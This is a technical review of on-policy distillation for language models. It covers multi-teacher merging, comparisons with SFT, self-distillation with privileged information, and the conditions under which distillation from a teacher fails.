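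*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models trained with this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation completely replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used to train the previous version. DeepSeek trained each specialist with SFT and then GRPO in its own domain. It also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties, so that one final model could offer all three.

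DeepSeek compares teacher and student over the whole vocabulary because it considered sampled-token estimates too noisy and prone to instability, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). To save memory, it stores the teacher's last internal vector at each position and recomputes the logits from it when needed. In the largest version of the model, that vector has 7,168 numbers, compared with about 128,000 logits.

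Other developers chose methods that require less computation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialists whose developers used only the sampled token, although their training program could compare the full vocabulary. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes full-vocabulary reverse KL with only two specialists, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

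*MOPD* (2026), which describes the method behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, provides the most direct measurements. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the merged student closed 91–95% of the gap between its starting score and the specialists' scores in every domain. On a normalised scale, it scored 5.5 points higher than the best alternative, from a set that included joint reinforcement learning, SFT and parameter merging. MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its teachers on most benchmarks. The paper also found that sampled-token and top-k losses performed about equally well, which supports using the one that takes less compute.

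However, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that after merging, the student recovered much more skill in some domains than in others, even when every prompt went to the right specialist. One cause is that the loss is summed over tokens, which gives longer responses more weight. If mathematics responses run to 10,000 tokens and chat responses to 500, mathematics gets twenty times the weight of chat for the same number of prompts.

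### Does the advantage over SFT survive careful tuning?

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, dispute that multi-teacher distillation produces better models than SFT. They trained specialists from a shared starting model and merged them by several methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The SFT data contained only teacher responses that succeeded at the task.

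With Qwen3-8B, SFT recovered 98.2% of the specialists' gains on a mixture of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. On three agentic tasks, SFT recovered 99.0% and on-policy distillation 99.3%. SFT took 26 GPU hours in the first setting and 18 in the second, while on-policy distillation took 383 and 416. The SFT hours exclude the time spent generating the teachers' responses, though developers generate these once and can reuse them. Neither method was consistently better on three other models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters either.

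Xie and colleagues then reran four published comparisons with better-tuned training and filtered SFT data. The table shows how many points higher on-policy distillation scored than SFT.

| Comparison | As published | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| *Open-MOPD* | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On-policy distillation still scored higher each time, but mostly by a small margin. For three of the four, the team tuned on the same benchmarks it reported, so these scores may be slightly inflated for both methods. Even so, the result casts doubt on any claimed advantage over SFT when the authors don't describe how they tuned the SFT run.

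A good part of SFT's improvement came from filtering, which in the main experiments raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7.0 percentage points and on-policy distillation's by at most 1.6. Filtering requires a way to check whether a response succeeded. Without one, on-policy distillation may keep more of its advantage, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

On-policy distillation also did somewhat less damage to other skills than SFT. Averaged over all four models and both settings, scores outside the trained domains fell by 3.6 points after SFT and 2.5 after on-policy distillation. The difference was much larger when a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned agentic tasks from 8-billion-parameter teachers. SFT recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains but lowered scores outside the trained domains by 14.8 points, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3% and lowered them by 3.3. This fits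 the evidence on forgetting from Thinking Machines and gives developers a reason to choose on-policy distillation even when SFT scores as well on the target tasks.

Two alternatives to distillation also performed well with Qwen3-8B. Joint reinforcement learning on all domains slightly exceeded the specialists' performance. Parameter merging, which adds up the changes that training made to each specialist, recovered 99.0% of the gains and takes only minutes on an ordinary processor. However, it recovered only 87.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it also did worse when the specialists' domains overlapped.

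Merging and distillation also work together. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging specialists that handle both images and text closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) starts from an equal merge and, during distillation, merges in more of each specialist whose skills the student is slow to recover. Across five domains, this recovered more of the specialists' skills on average than distillation from the equal merge alone.

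### Can a student pass its teacher?

Ordinary on-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher exactly, which suggests that the student cannot surpass the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reward extrapolation as a way past this limit. The method uses a third model, the reference, which in the simplest case is the student before training. If the teacher is that same model after reinforcement learning, comparing the teacher with the reference shows which tokens reinforcement learning made more probable. Reward extrapolation trains the student to move its token probabilities further in that direction than the teacher's.

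Let p be the student's current probability for a sampled token, q the teacher's and p₀ the reference's. The advantage becomes

A = ln(q / p) + (λ − 1) · ln(q / p₀).

With λ = 1, the second term vanishes and this is ordinary on-policy distillation. With λ above 1, a token that the teacher's training made more probable gets an extra reward. The ideal student then gives each token a probability proportional to q · (q / p₀)^(λ−1). In the earlier example of a student completing "The capital of Australia is", the targets would be:

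| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| λ = 1 (the teacher) | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| λ = 1.25 | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| λ = 1.5 | 9% | 83% | 8% |

Extrapolation helps here because training made the teacher more likely to give the right answer. If training had made Sydney more likely instead, extrapolation would have amplified the error.

Yang and colleagues call the method ExOPD when λ is above 1. They trained two specialists from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, one for mathematics and one for code, then merged them into the original model. The scores are averages over four mathematics and three coding benchmarks:

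| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in that domain | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The ExOPD student beat the relevant specialist on all seven benchmarks. The gains are small and might exist only because the teachers stopped training too early. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average to 46.9. A student that learned from the original mathematics teacher alone reached 48.0 after 50 steps of ExOPD.

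The method works only in a narrow range of λ. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student was exploiting tokens for which the ratio q / p₀ was large by accident. ExOPD's responses also kept getting longer, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

The 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 in mathematics after ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3 after ExOPD, well below the 59.7 average of its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Choosing a reference model is also a problem when the teacher is much larger, because the difference between teacher and student reflects their sizes as well as the teacher's training. Using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference improved results in a separate test with a smaller teacher, but developers don't always publish that version.

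The change that training makes in one model can also be transferred to another. Song and Zheng describe Δ-MOPD, which adds the change in each specialist's logits to the logits of the student's starting model, so the student has a target even when the specialists come from a different starting point. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds a target for a stronger student by combining an 8-billion-parameter model with the contrast between two 4-billion-parameter models. Running three models instead of one teacher made each training step only 20% slower, because generating the rollouts takes most of the time.

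### Adding a reward for the outcome

A more obvious way past the teacher is to reward correct answers as well. A teacher's score measures agreement, so a student that finds a correct solution the teacher dislikes gets a penalty for it. A verifiable reward could offset that penalty. The simplest combination adds the two advantages with a weight α:

A = ln(q / p) + α · (the rollout's GRPO advantage).

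Suppose a correct rollout has a GRPO advantage of +1 and contains a token with a teacher score of −1.10. With α = 1, the total is −0.10, so the token still becomes slightly less probable. With α = 2, the total is +0.90, so the token becomes more probable. The teacher's term also provides a signal when all rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, where GRPO alone provides none.

Thinking Machines mentions combining outcome rewards with distillation only as a promising direction for future research, and the developers of Motif 3 switched outcome rewards off during distillation. The more established practice is to train specialists with outcome rewards, then distill them into one student. *MOPD* reports that its method supports several rounds of this, with each new set of specialists trained from the merged student. The student can then surpass its first teachers by learning from later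 ones that have improved on them.

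## Can a model be its own teacher?

Distilling from a larger model or from specialists requires an already trained teacher. On-policy self-distillation instead uses two copies of the same model. The student copy is given only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher copy is given the prompt and *privileged information*, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or an error message, and scores each token of the student's response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

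One prompt in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* asks for the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher also sees the solution: f′(x) = 6x + 2, so f′(2) = 14. Suppose the student forgets to double the 3 and writes "f′(x) = 3x + 2, so f′(2) = 3(2) + 2 = 8". With invented probabilities, the scores just after "f′(x) =" might be:

| Next token | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
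| Teacher's probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Advantage if sampled | +0.46 | −2.08 |

The two copies can have identical parameters and still assign different probabilities here, because they depend on everything in each copy's context. The teacher's context already contains "f′(x) = 6x + 2", which makes 6 a far more likely continuation. The penalty therefore falls on the token where the student went wrong.

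At the end of the response, the student's arithmetic, 3(2) + 2 = 8, is correct, but the teacher was given 14 as the answer. If the teacher assigns 14 a higher probability than the student does, training makes the student more likely to write "3(2) + 2 = 14", which doesn't follow from its working.

### Learning from worked solutions

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* calls its method OPSD, for On-Policy Self-Distillation. For a response y of T tokens, the loss is a forward KL averaged over positions:

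loss = (1/T) · Σ KL(model given problem, solution and earlier tokens of y || model given problem and earlier tokens of y).

The program updates only the student's side. It also caps how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss, because style words such as "wait" and "maybe" would otherwise dominate it. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average divergence was 0.85 on style words and 0.14 on mathematical ones.

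The experiments used Qwen3 models and up to 30,000 problems with solutions. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions:

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SFT on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, peak | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, step 100 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, peak | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

OPSD's peak row reports the score of the best checkpoint for each competition separately. For the 4B model, these are three different checkpoints. The best single checkpoint averages 62.8 for the 4B model and 64.3 for the 8B model. So OPSD clearly beat GRPO on the smallest model and roughly matched it on the other two.

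OPSD did so with much less sampled text. It sampled one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000 each, so GRPO's total limit per problem was 125 times higher. However, the dataset was a poor fit for GRPO. On the smallest model, more than half of GRPO's batches soon had no differences in reward to learn from. Discarding groups in which every response gets the same reward, as *DAPO* does, would probably have given a stronger baseline.

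### Learning from demonstrations

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, apply the idea to teaching a model new skills without damaging old ones. In their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher receives an example response to the same question and an instruction to answer in its own way. They derive the objective as a reverse KL but find that forward KL works best in practice.

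They compared SDFT with SFT on the same demonstrations, and with SFT followed by the repair step from Thinking Machines, in which the original model acts as teacher on general prompts. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on six tests of existing abilities:

| | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
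| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT and forgot much less. This may be partly because the teacher stays close to the original model. On tool use, the teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the model trained with SFT. Training the student on its own text also helped, since training it on responses from the same teacher gave worse results.

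Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. The model answered 80% of direct questions with every detail correct after SFT, and 89% after SDFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after SDFT.

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues did not run GRPO, which needs a reward that demonstrations don't provide. SDFT samples one response per prompt while GRPO samples a group, but without a direct comparison, how much compute this saves is unknown.

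### Learning from feedback on the attempt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the privileged information can be feedback on what the student wrote, rather than a worked solution or demonstration that existed beforehand. In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". With that feedback in its context, the teacher lowers the probability of the tokens that set the end of the range, even though it hasn't been shown a corrected function.

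For code, the feedback is an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher receives that attempt instead. SDPO's loss is a top-k Jensen–Shannon divergence with k = 100.

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generations. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the tests held back, so the result is better evidence of faster learning on those problems than of skill at new ones. At step 60, accuracy was 39.9% with only error output as feedback, 42.6% with only successful attempts and 48.3% with both.

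On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was successful attempts, SDPO beat GRPO by about three points on average after five hours of training, though GRPO won three of the ten comparisons. Most of the average gain comes from one comparison, Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry (80.0% for SDPO against 56.7% for GRPO), and without it the lead shrinks to one point.

SDPO can also work on one hard problem at a time. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO had a 53% chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. For most of the hard problems tested, the teacher could not write a correct solution at the start either, even with feedback, but it could still identify tokens worth changing.

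### Should the teacher change during training?

The teacher can share the student's current parameters (a *live* teacher), keep the initial ones (*frozen*), or follow the student slowly. The usual slow version is an exponential moving average (EMA), which updates the teacher's parameters after each step:

new teacher = α · student + (1 − α) · old teacher.

With α = 0.01, the initial parameters still make up 37% of the teacher after 100 steps. With α = 0.05, they make up less than 1%. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* compared these choices on the programming problems, along with a "trust-region" teacher that blends the current model with the initial one:

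| Teacher | Best accuracy within 90 steps |
|---|---|
| Live | 36.1% |
| Frozen | 48.8% |
| EMA, α = 0.01 | 49.3% |
| Trust-region, α = 0.01 | 50.6% |

The live teacher eventually made training diverge. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same instability with SDFT, and explain that small random changes in the student also change the teacher, which can then amplify those changes. A frozen teacher avoids this but cannot pass on anything the student has learned since the teacher was frozen. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, a frozen teacher was clearly worse than an EMA teacher, but the gap in the table above is within the margin of error. OPSD uses a frozen teacher for stability.

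An EMA teacher can also amplify an unwanted change in the student. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with SDPO and got better results from a frozen teacher than from an EMA teacher with α = 0.05 (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*). Training made the student more confident, the EMA updates made the teacher more confident too, and the teacher then pushed the student further in the same direction.

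The choice of teacher also affects memory use. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, claim that self-distillation typically saves 40–60% of GPU memory compared with an external teacher, but give no measurements. A live teacher shares the student's parameters, whereas a frozen or averaged teacher normally needs a second set. OPSD avoids this by training only a small add-on to the model, so switching the add-on off recovers the frozen teacher.

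### The model has to make use of what it sees

A model can't teach itself much if the extra context barely changes its predictions or makes them worse. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but beat it by four points with the 7-billion version and seven with the 14-billion version. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. Mixing GRPO's advantage into SDPO helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

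OPSD shows the opposite pattern, with its largest gain on its smallest model. Following a complete worked solution may be easier for a model than working out what went wrong from an error message, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model also had the most room to improve. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* itself warns that a solution does not help when the problem is beyond the model's comprehension. None of these experiments trained a model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the trend among much larger models is unknown.

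### Steps the student could not justify

The "3(2) + 2 = 14" example is one case of a general problem. The teacher's probabilities depend on the solution, which the student never sees. *DemoPSD* (2026) expresses this as a positive mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution, given the problem and the text so far, which means that knowing the solution still helps to predict what the teacher would write next. A student that reasons only from the problem cannot match such a teacher exactly. It can come closer by memorising which answer goes with which training problem, which *DemoPSD* calls *leakage*. Early in training, the useful part of the teacher's signal dominates and scores rise quickly. As the student approaches the teacher, the part specific to each solution comes to dominate.

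*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes this harm to the kind of privileged information, not to self-distillation itself. That seems right for the examples here. "Don't include n" describes a fault in the student's program, while a reference solution can contain an idea that the student could not have reached from what it had written. The student can also copy the teacher's phrasing. After SDFT, some responses began with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

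*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) claims that no way of updating the teacher can combine stable training, sustained improvement and freedom from leakage. It proposes RLSD, in which a verifiable reward decides whether a rollout's tokens become more or less probable, and the teacher only adjusts the size of that change. In a failed rollout, the mistaken "3" from the derivative example would get a larger penalty than other tokens, up to a fixed limit. A "14" in the same rollout would get a smaller penalty but never a reward. However, RLSD needs a checkable answer and learns nothing from groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. *iSDFT* (2026) keeps distillation but moves the student only part of the way towards the teacher.

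*CEPO* (2026) reports that models scored lower after training with OPSD and SDPO than before it on four of five benchmarks. *CEPO* proposes a competing method, so these results need independent confirmation.

### Reasoning that is too short and too confident

SDPO's responses averaged less than a third the length of GRPO's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* counts this as an improvement, and in its examples GRPO's longer responses repeat the same reasoning without making progress. But Kim and colleagues found that this shortening can remove something useful in mathematics.

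In one experiment, researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems and counted ten words that often mark doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Without help, the model used 183 of these words per response and wrote about 13,000 tokens. With a full solution in its context, it used nine and wrote 1,900 tokens. The researchers then ran SFT separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on the unaided responses lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the guided ones lowered it to 20.2%. Every training response was correct, so wrong answers in the data cannot explain the drop. The guided responses left out the searching and checking that a model needs when it doesn't have the solution.

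On-policy training did not prevent this. SDPO with full solutions cut the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solutions and leaving only the final write-up made the drop smaller. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing expressions of doubt were a cause by penalising the ten words during GRPO, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This supports their explanation, but penalising common words in correct solutions might also lower scores in other ways.

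Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO did well in chemistry and programming because the problems varied little. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the programming set uses the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. A model that has learned a familiar procedure can answer without expressing doubt. Their mathematics set, by contrast, had about 14,000 problems, and the evaluation used new ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 of those problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter responses. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even in training.

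OPSD's gains in mathematics seem to contradict these results, but they came from far less training. Its 100 steps used 3,200 rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens, while 100 steps in Kim and colleagues' main setup used about 200,000 rollouts of up to 20,480 tokens. OPSD's cap on style words, which include "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", may also have protected expressions of doubt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* warns that performance can collapse after 100 steps, which fits *DemoPSD*'s account of early gains followed by harm. The training score may not reveal the harm in time. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, SDPO kept pace with GRPO on the training problems while its AIME 2024 score steadily fell.

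## When does on-policy distillation fail?

A higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, on mathematics with each of two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the student's family that scored slightly higher than JustRL. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher when trained with JustRL, but did not improve with the 7B teacher.

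Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, repeated this comparison and added other pairs. The last two rows are for programming and the rest for mathematics:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's lead (points) | Student's gain (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (the student after RL) | 17 | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 18 | 2.8 | 16% |
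| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B (R1-Distill-7B after RL) | 31 | 6.3 | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 14 | 2.1 | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL | 48 | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B after RL | 10 | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6 | 0.8 | 13% |

Students learned most of what a reinforcement-trained version of themselves could do, and much less of what a larger model could do.

### Compatible, but with something to teach

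Li and colleagues propose that on-policy distillation succeeds only when the teacher and student have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher has capabilities that the student has not already acquired.

For the first condition, they trained the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had similar scores. The teachers were Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode and Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO. The GRPO teacher consistently produced the better student. To measure compatibility, the researchers listed the student's and teacher's 16 most probable next tokens at every position in the student's text and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. This *overlap ratio* started higher with the GRPO teacher. The other teacher's overlap ratio caught up later, but its student's scores did not.

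Compatibility may not be the whole explanation. The distillation prompts came from the same collection of problems the GRPO teacher had trained on, and Li and colleagues show in another experiment that using prompts from the teacher's training data helps.

For the second condition, they compared teachers before and after reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B had been trained in much the same way as their smaller students, and the students gained little from them. Students gained more from the versions of both teachers trained with reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the difference was large for the Qwen pair, where the share of the gap closed rose from 14% with the original teacher to 48% with the reinforcement-trained one, but small for the DeepSeek pair, where it rose from 16% to 20%.

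A third experiment reversed the distillation, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it came from, as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When R1-Distill-7B was the teacher instead, the student's score fell to about the same level along an almost identical curve, even though this teacher scored higher than the student.

Li and colleagues conclude that the 1.5B and 7B models predict nearly the same tokens when given this student's text. If so, training on the 7B model's predictions would move JustRL back towards its old behaviour and change R1-Distill-1.5B little, since it already behaves that way. Thinking Machines deliberately used the same effect to restore forgotten behaviour, with an earlier version of a model as the teacher, but here it erased a useful skill.

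The two conditions are in tension, since a teacher identical to the student would be perfectly compatible but have nothing to teach. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, R1-Distill-1.5B started closer to R1-Distill-7B, the teacher that failed, than to JustRL, with initial losses of 0.136 and 0.455 respectively. Nobody has yet given a threshold for either condition that a developer could check before training, so the conditions are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

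### What happens inside a successful run

With JustRL as the teacher, the overlap ratio rose from about 72% to 91%, or from about 11.5 to 14.6 shared tokens out of 16. The ratio hardly changed with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher.

The shared tokens held 97–99% of the probability throughout, so the tokens that joined the list can't have mattered much by themselves. The student learned mostly by shifting probability among tokens that were already likely under both models, which is why training on the shared tokens alone was enough. Training only on the tokens that appeared in one list but not the other was clearly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the process reinforces itself, because as the student gives more probability to shared tokens that the teacher favours, other tokens drop out of its top 16.

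The failing runs stopped learning while the models still disagreed. By the end of 200 updates, Zhao and colleagues' loss had fallen by an average of 96% with the two teachers derived from the student, but only 25% with the five larger teachers. They analyse this with an idealised model of training in very small steps, where the loss L shrinks at the relative rate

2μ(1 + α), with μ = (size of the gradient)² / (2L).

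The gradient is the direction and strength of the update, so μ measures the learning signal relative to the remaining disagreement. The other term, α, is positive if changes in what the student writes help reduce the loss and negative if they tend to increase it. In the larger-teacher runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed, their estimate of μ fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. Measurements of α showed no consistent pattern. The estimate of μ includes sampling noise and does not explain why the signal weakened.

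Even in these cases, the teacher's scores usually distinguished correct rollouts from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues averaged the token scores of each rollout and found that R1-Distill-7B's average was higher for a correct rollout than for an incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. They suspect that the 7B teacher's scores at different positions push the parameters in conflicting directions, so their effects partly cancel, but they did not test this.

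*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such interference. When an update covered a single position, the sampled token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage. In ordinary training, where thousands of positions change the same parameters, it did so only about half the time. But the same pattern appeared across different teacher–student pairs, so interference alone does not explain why one teacher succeeds and another fails.

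### Two repairs and their costs

Li and colleagues' first fix is to warm up the student with SFT on Qwen3-4B's responses to 200,000 mathematics problems before on-policy distillation. The warmed-up student started distillation with a higher overlap ratio, trained more smoothly and finished with better scores than a student trained with distillation alone.

The warm-up requires generating 200,000 responses and running an extra stage of training. The comparison also favours the warm-up because the other student never saw those responses or received equivalent training.

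Zhao and colleagues tried a warm-up with R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B as teachers, and it did not help:

| Student and teacher | Distillation only | Warm-up, then distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, R1-Distill-7B | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 22.7% | 22.6% |

Li and colleagues' student was a pretrained model with no post-training, whereas these two students had already been through training much like their teachers'. That difference would account for both results, because a warm-up can bring the student's style closer to the teacher's but can't give the teacher anything new to teach.

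The other fix is to use prompts that resemble the teacher's training data. Changing only the wording around each problem to match JustRL's training format raised the share of the gap the student closed from about 80% to 85%. In a separate test, distilling from the GRPO teacher worked better with problems used in that teacher's reinforcement learning than with other math problems.

Training on problems that match the teacher's training data also made the student's choices less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems. Developers who use another developer's model as the teacher may not know what it trained on. Although the student learned more from the matching problems, its overlap ratio was lower because probability became concentrated on fewer shared tokens. A rising overlap ratio is therefore a useful sign within one run, but the ratio is a poor way to compare runs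 on different prompts.

### Long responses and agents

The longer a student's response gets, the more likely it is to contain something the teacher would not generate. The teacher then scores every later token in that unfamiliar context.

Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL as the teacher, under six limits on response length. Limits of 500 and 1,000 tokens left too little text to learn from, while 3,000 and 7,000 gave the best results. At 10,000 and 15,000, scores levelled off or declined, and the overlap ratio dropped sharply late in training. The trouble began at the end of the responses, where both models first became less certain about the tokens, and spread towards the beginning over further updates.

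In another test, the teacher took over from the student partway through responses of more than 16,000 tokens. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. The test measures whether the teacher can rescue a response, which is different from whether it can score one. In the SDPO experiments, teachers that could not solve a problem still identified tokens worth changing. Responses this long are also more likely than average to have gone wrong early.

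Li and colleagues infer that on-policy distillation may not extend well to agents that act over many steps, though they experimented only on mathematics. The concern is reasonable because an agent's mistakes change its environment as well as its text. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the teacher must score every later step in a situation it would not have caused, so the recovery condition from DAgger applies here too.

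On-policy distillation can still work on tasks with many steps. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with up to 30 turns per task. The student's success rate rose from 21.9% to 90.6%, compared with the teacher's 95.3%. Each turn was short, at most 512 tokens, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, a kind of teacher that also works well in mathematics. For long tasks, Li and colleagues suggest either scoring tokens only over short segments and adding an outcome reward for the whole task, or gradually lengthening the scored part during training.

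### The weakness of a single token's score

Fu and colleagues also examined the sampled-token loss. They call it *biased* relative to the sequence-level objective, though it is correct on average for the per-token objective.

In exchange, the sampled token-level update has much less variance. Suppose a response has T tokens, no advantage is larger than B, and no token's gradient is larger than G. The token-level update adds up T products of an advantage and a gradient, so its size is at most TBG. The sequence-level update, in its basic form, multiplies the sum of all T advantages by the sum of all T gradients, so its size can reach T²BG. Variance depends on the square of these sizes, so its worst-case bound grows as T² for the token-level update and T⁴ for the sequence-level update.

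These are upper limits, and the values in real training may be far lower. In a toy experiment that trained a small network to move a point towards a target, the sequence-level version did have more variance and often drifted away from the target.

The token-level version has three weaknesses of its own, according to Fu and colleagues:

- *Lopsided scores.* Most sampled tokens get a negative advantage, so the few positive ones have a large influence. Some of these are filler words that do little for the quality of the response.
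- *Unfamiliar text.* The teacher's probabilities become a poor guide to quality after the student has written something the teacher would not have.
- *Mismatched tokens.* Two models may divide the same tag into different pieces or use different markers to end a response. The teacher then penalises a token even though the student meant the right thing.

Their remedy compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. It also excludes very improbable tokens when the student writes its rollouts. A separate fix leaves problematic special tokens out of the loss. The student was the same Qwen2.5 model, this time with OpenThinker3-7B as its mathematics teacher, and the scores are averages over five benchmarks:

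| | Mathematics only | Mathematics alternating with ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Sampled token, special tokens left out | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Teacher's top 32 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top 32, special tokens left out | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Teacher | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is a relative increase, from 34.8 to 41.7, or 6.9 points. In the mathematics-only runs, most of the improvement came from leaving out special tokens. These figures are also noisy because they come from one attempt per problem. Five more problems solved on AIME 2024 account for 3.3 of the 4.3 points gained by leaving out special tokens.

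The new loss also needs the restriction on rollouts. Without the restriction, the student scored 17.7% on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem, compared with 20.4% for sampled-token training. Adding the restriction raised these scores to 23.6% and 21.6%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues show that a single mismatched token can make on-policy distillation collapse. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and their teacher, Qwen3-8B, end responses with different tokens. Training penalised the student's end token, but the student hardly ever sampled the teacher's, so it learned to avoid its own without learning to use the teacher's. Responses grew longer and more repetitive until many never finished. Aligning the two tokens, or leaving them out of the loss, prevented the collapse.

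In another pair, with the same student and a different teacher, one end marker had an advantage of −22.5, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. Among the 200 positions examined, this token accounted for 32% of all the influence that positions had on one another. Checking the special tokens takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it before changing the loss.

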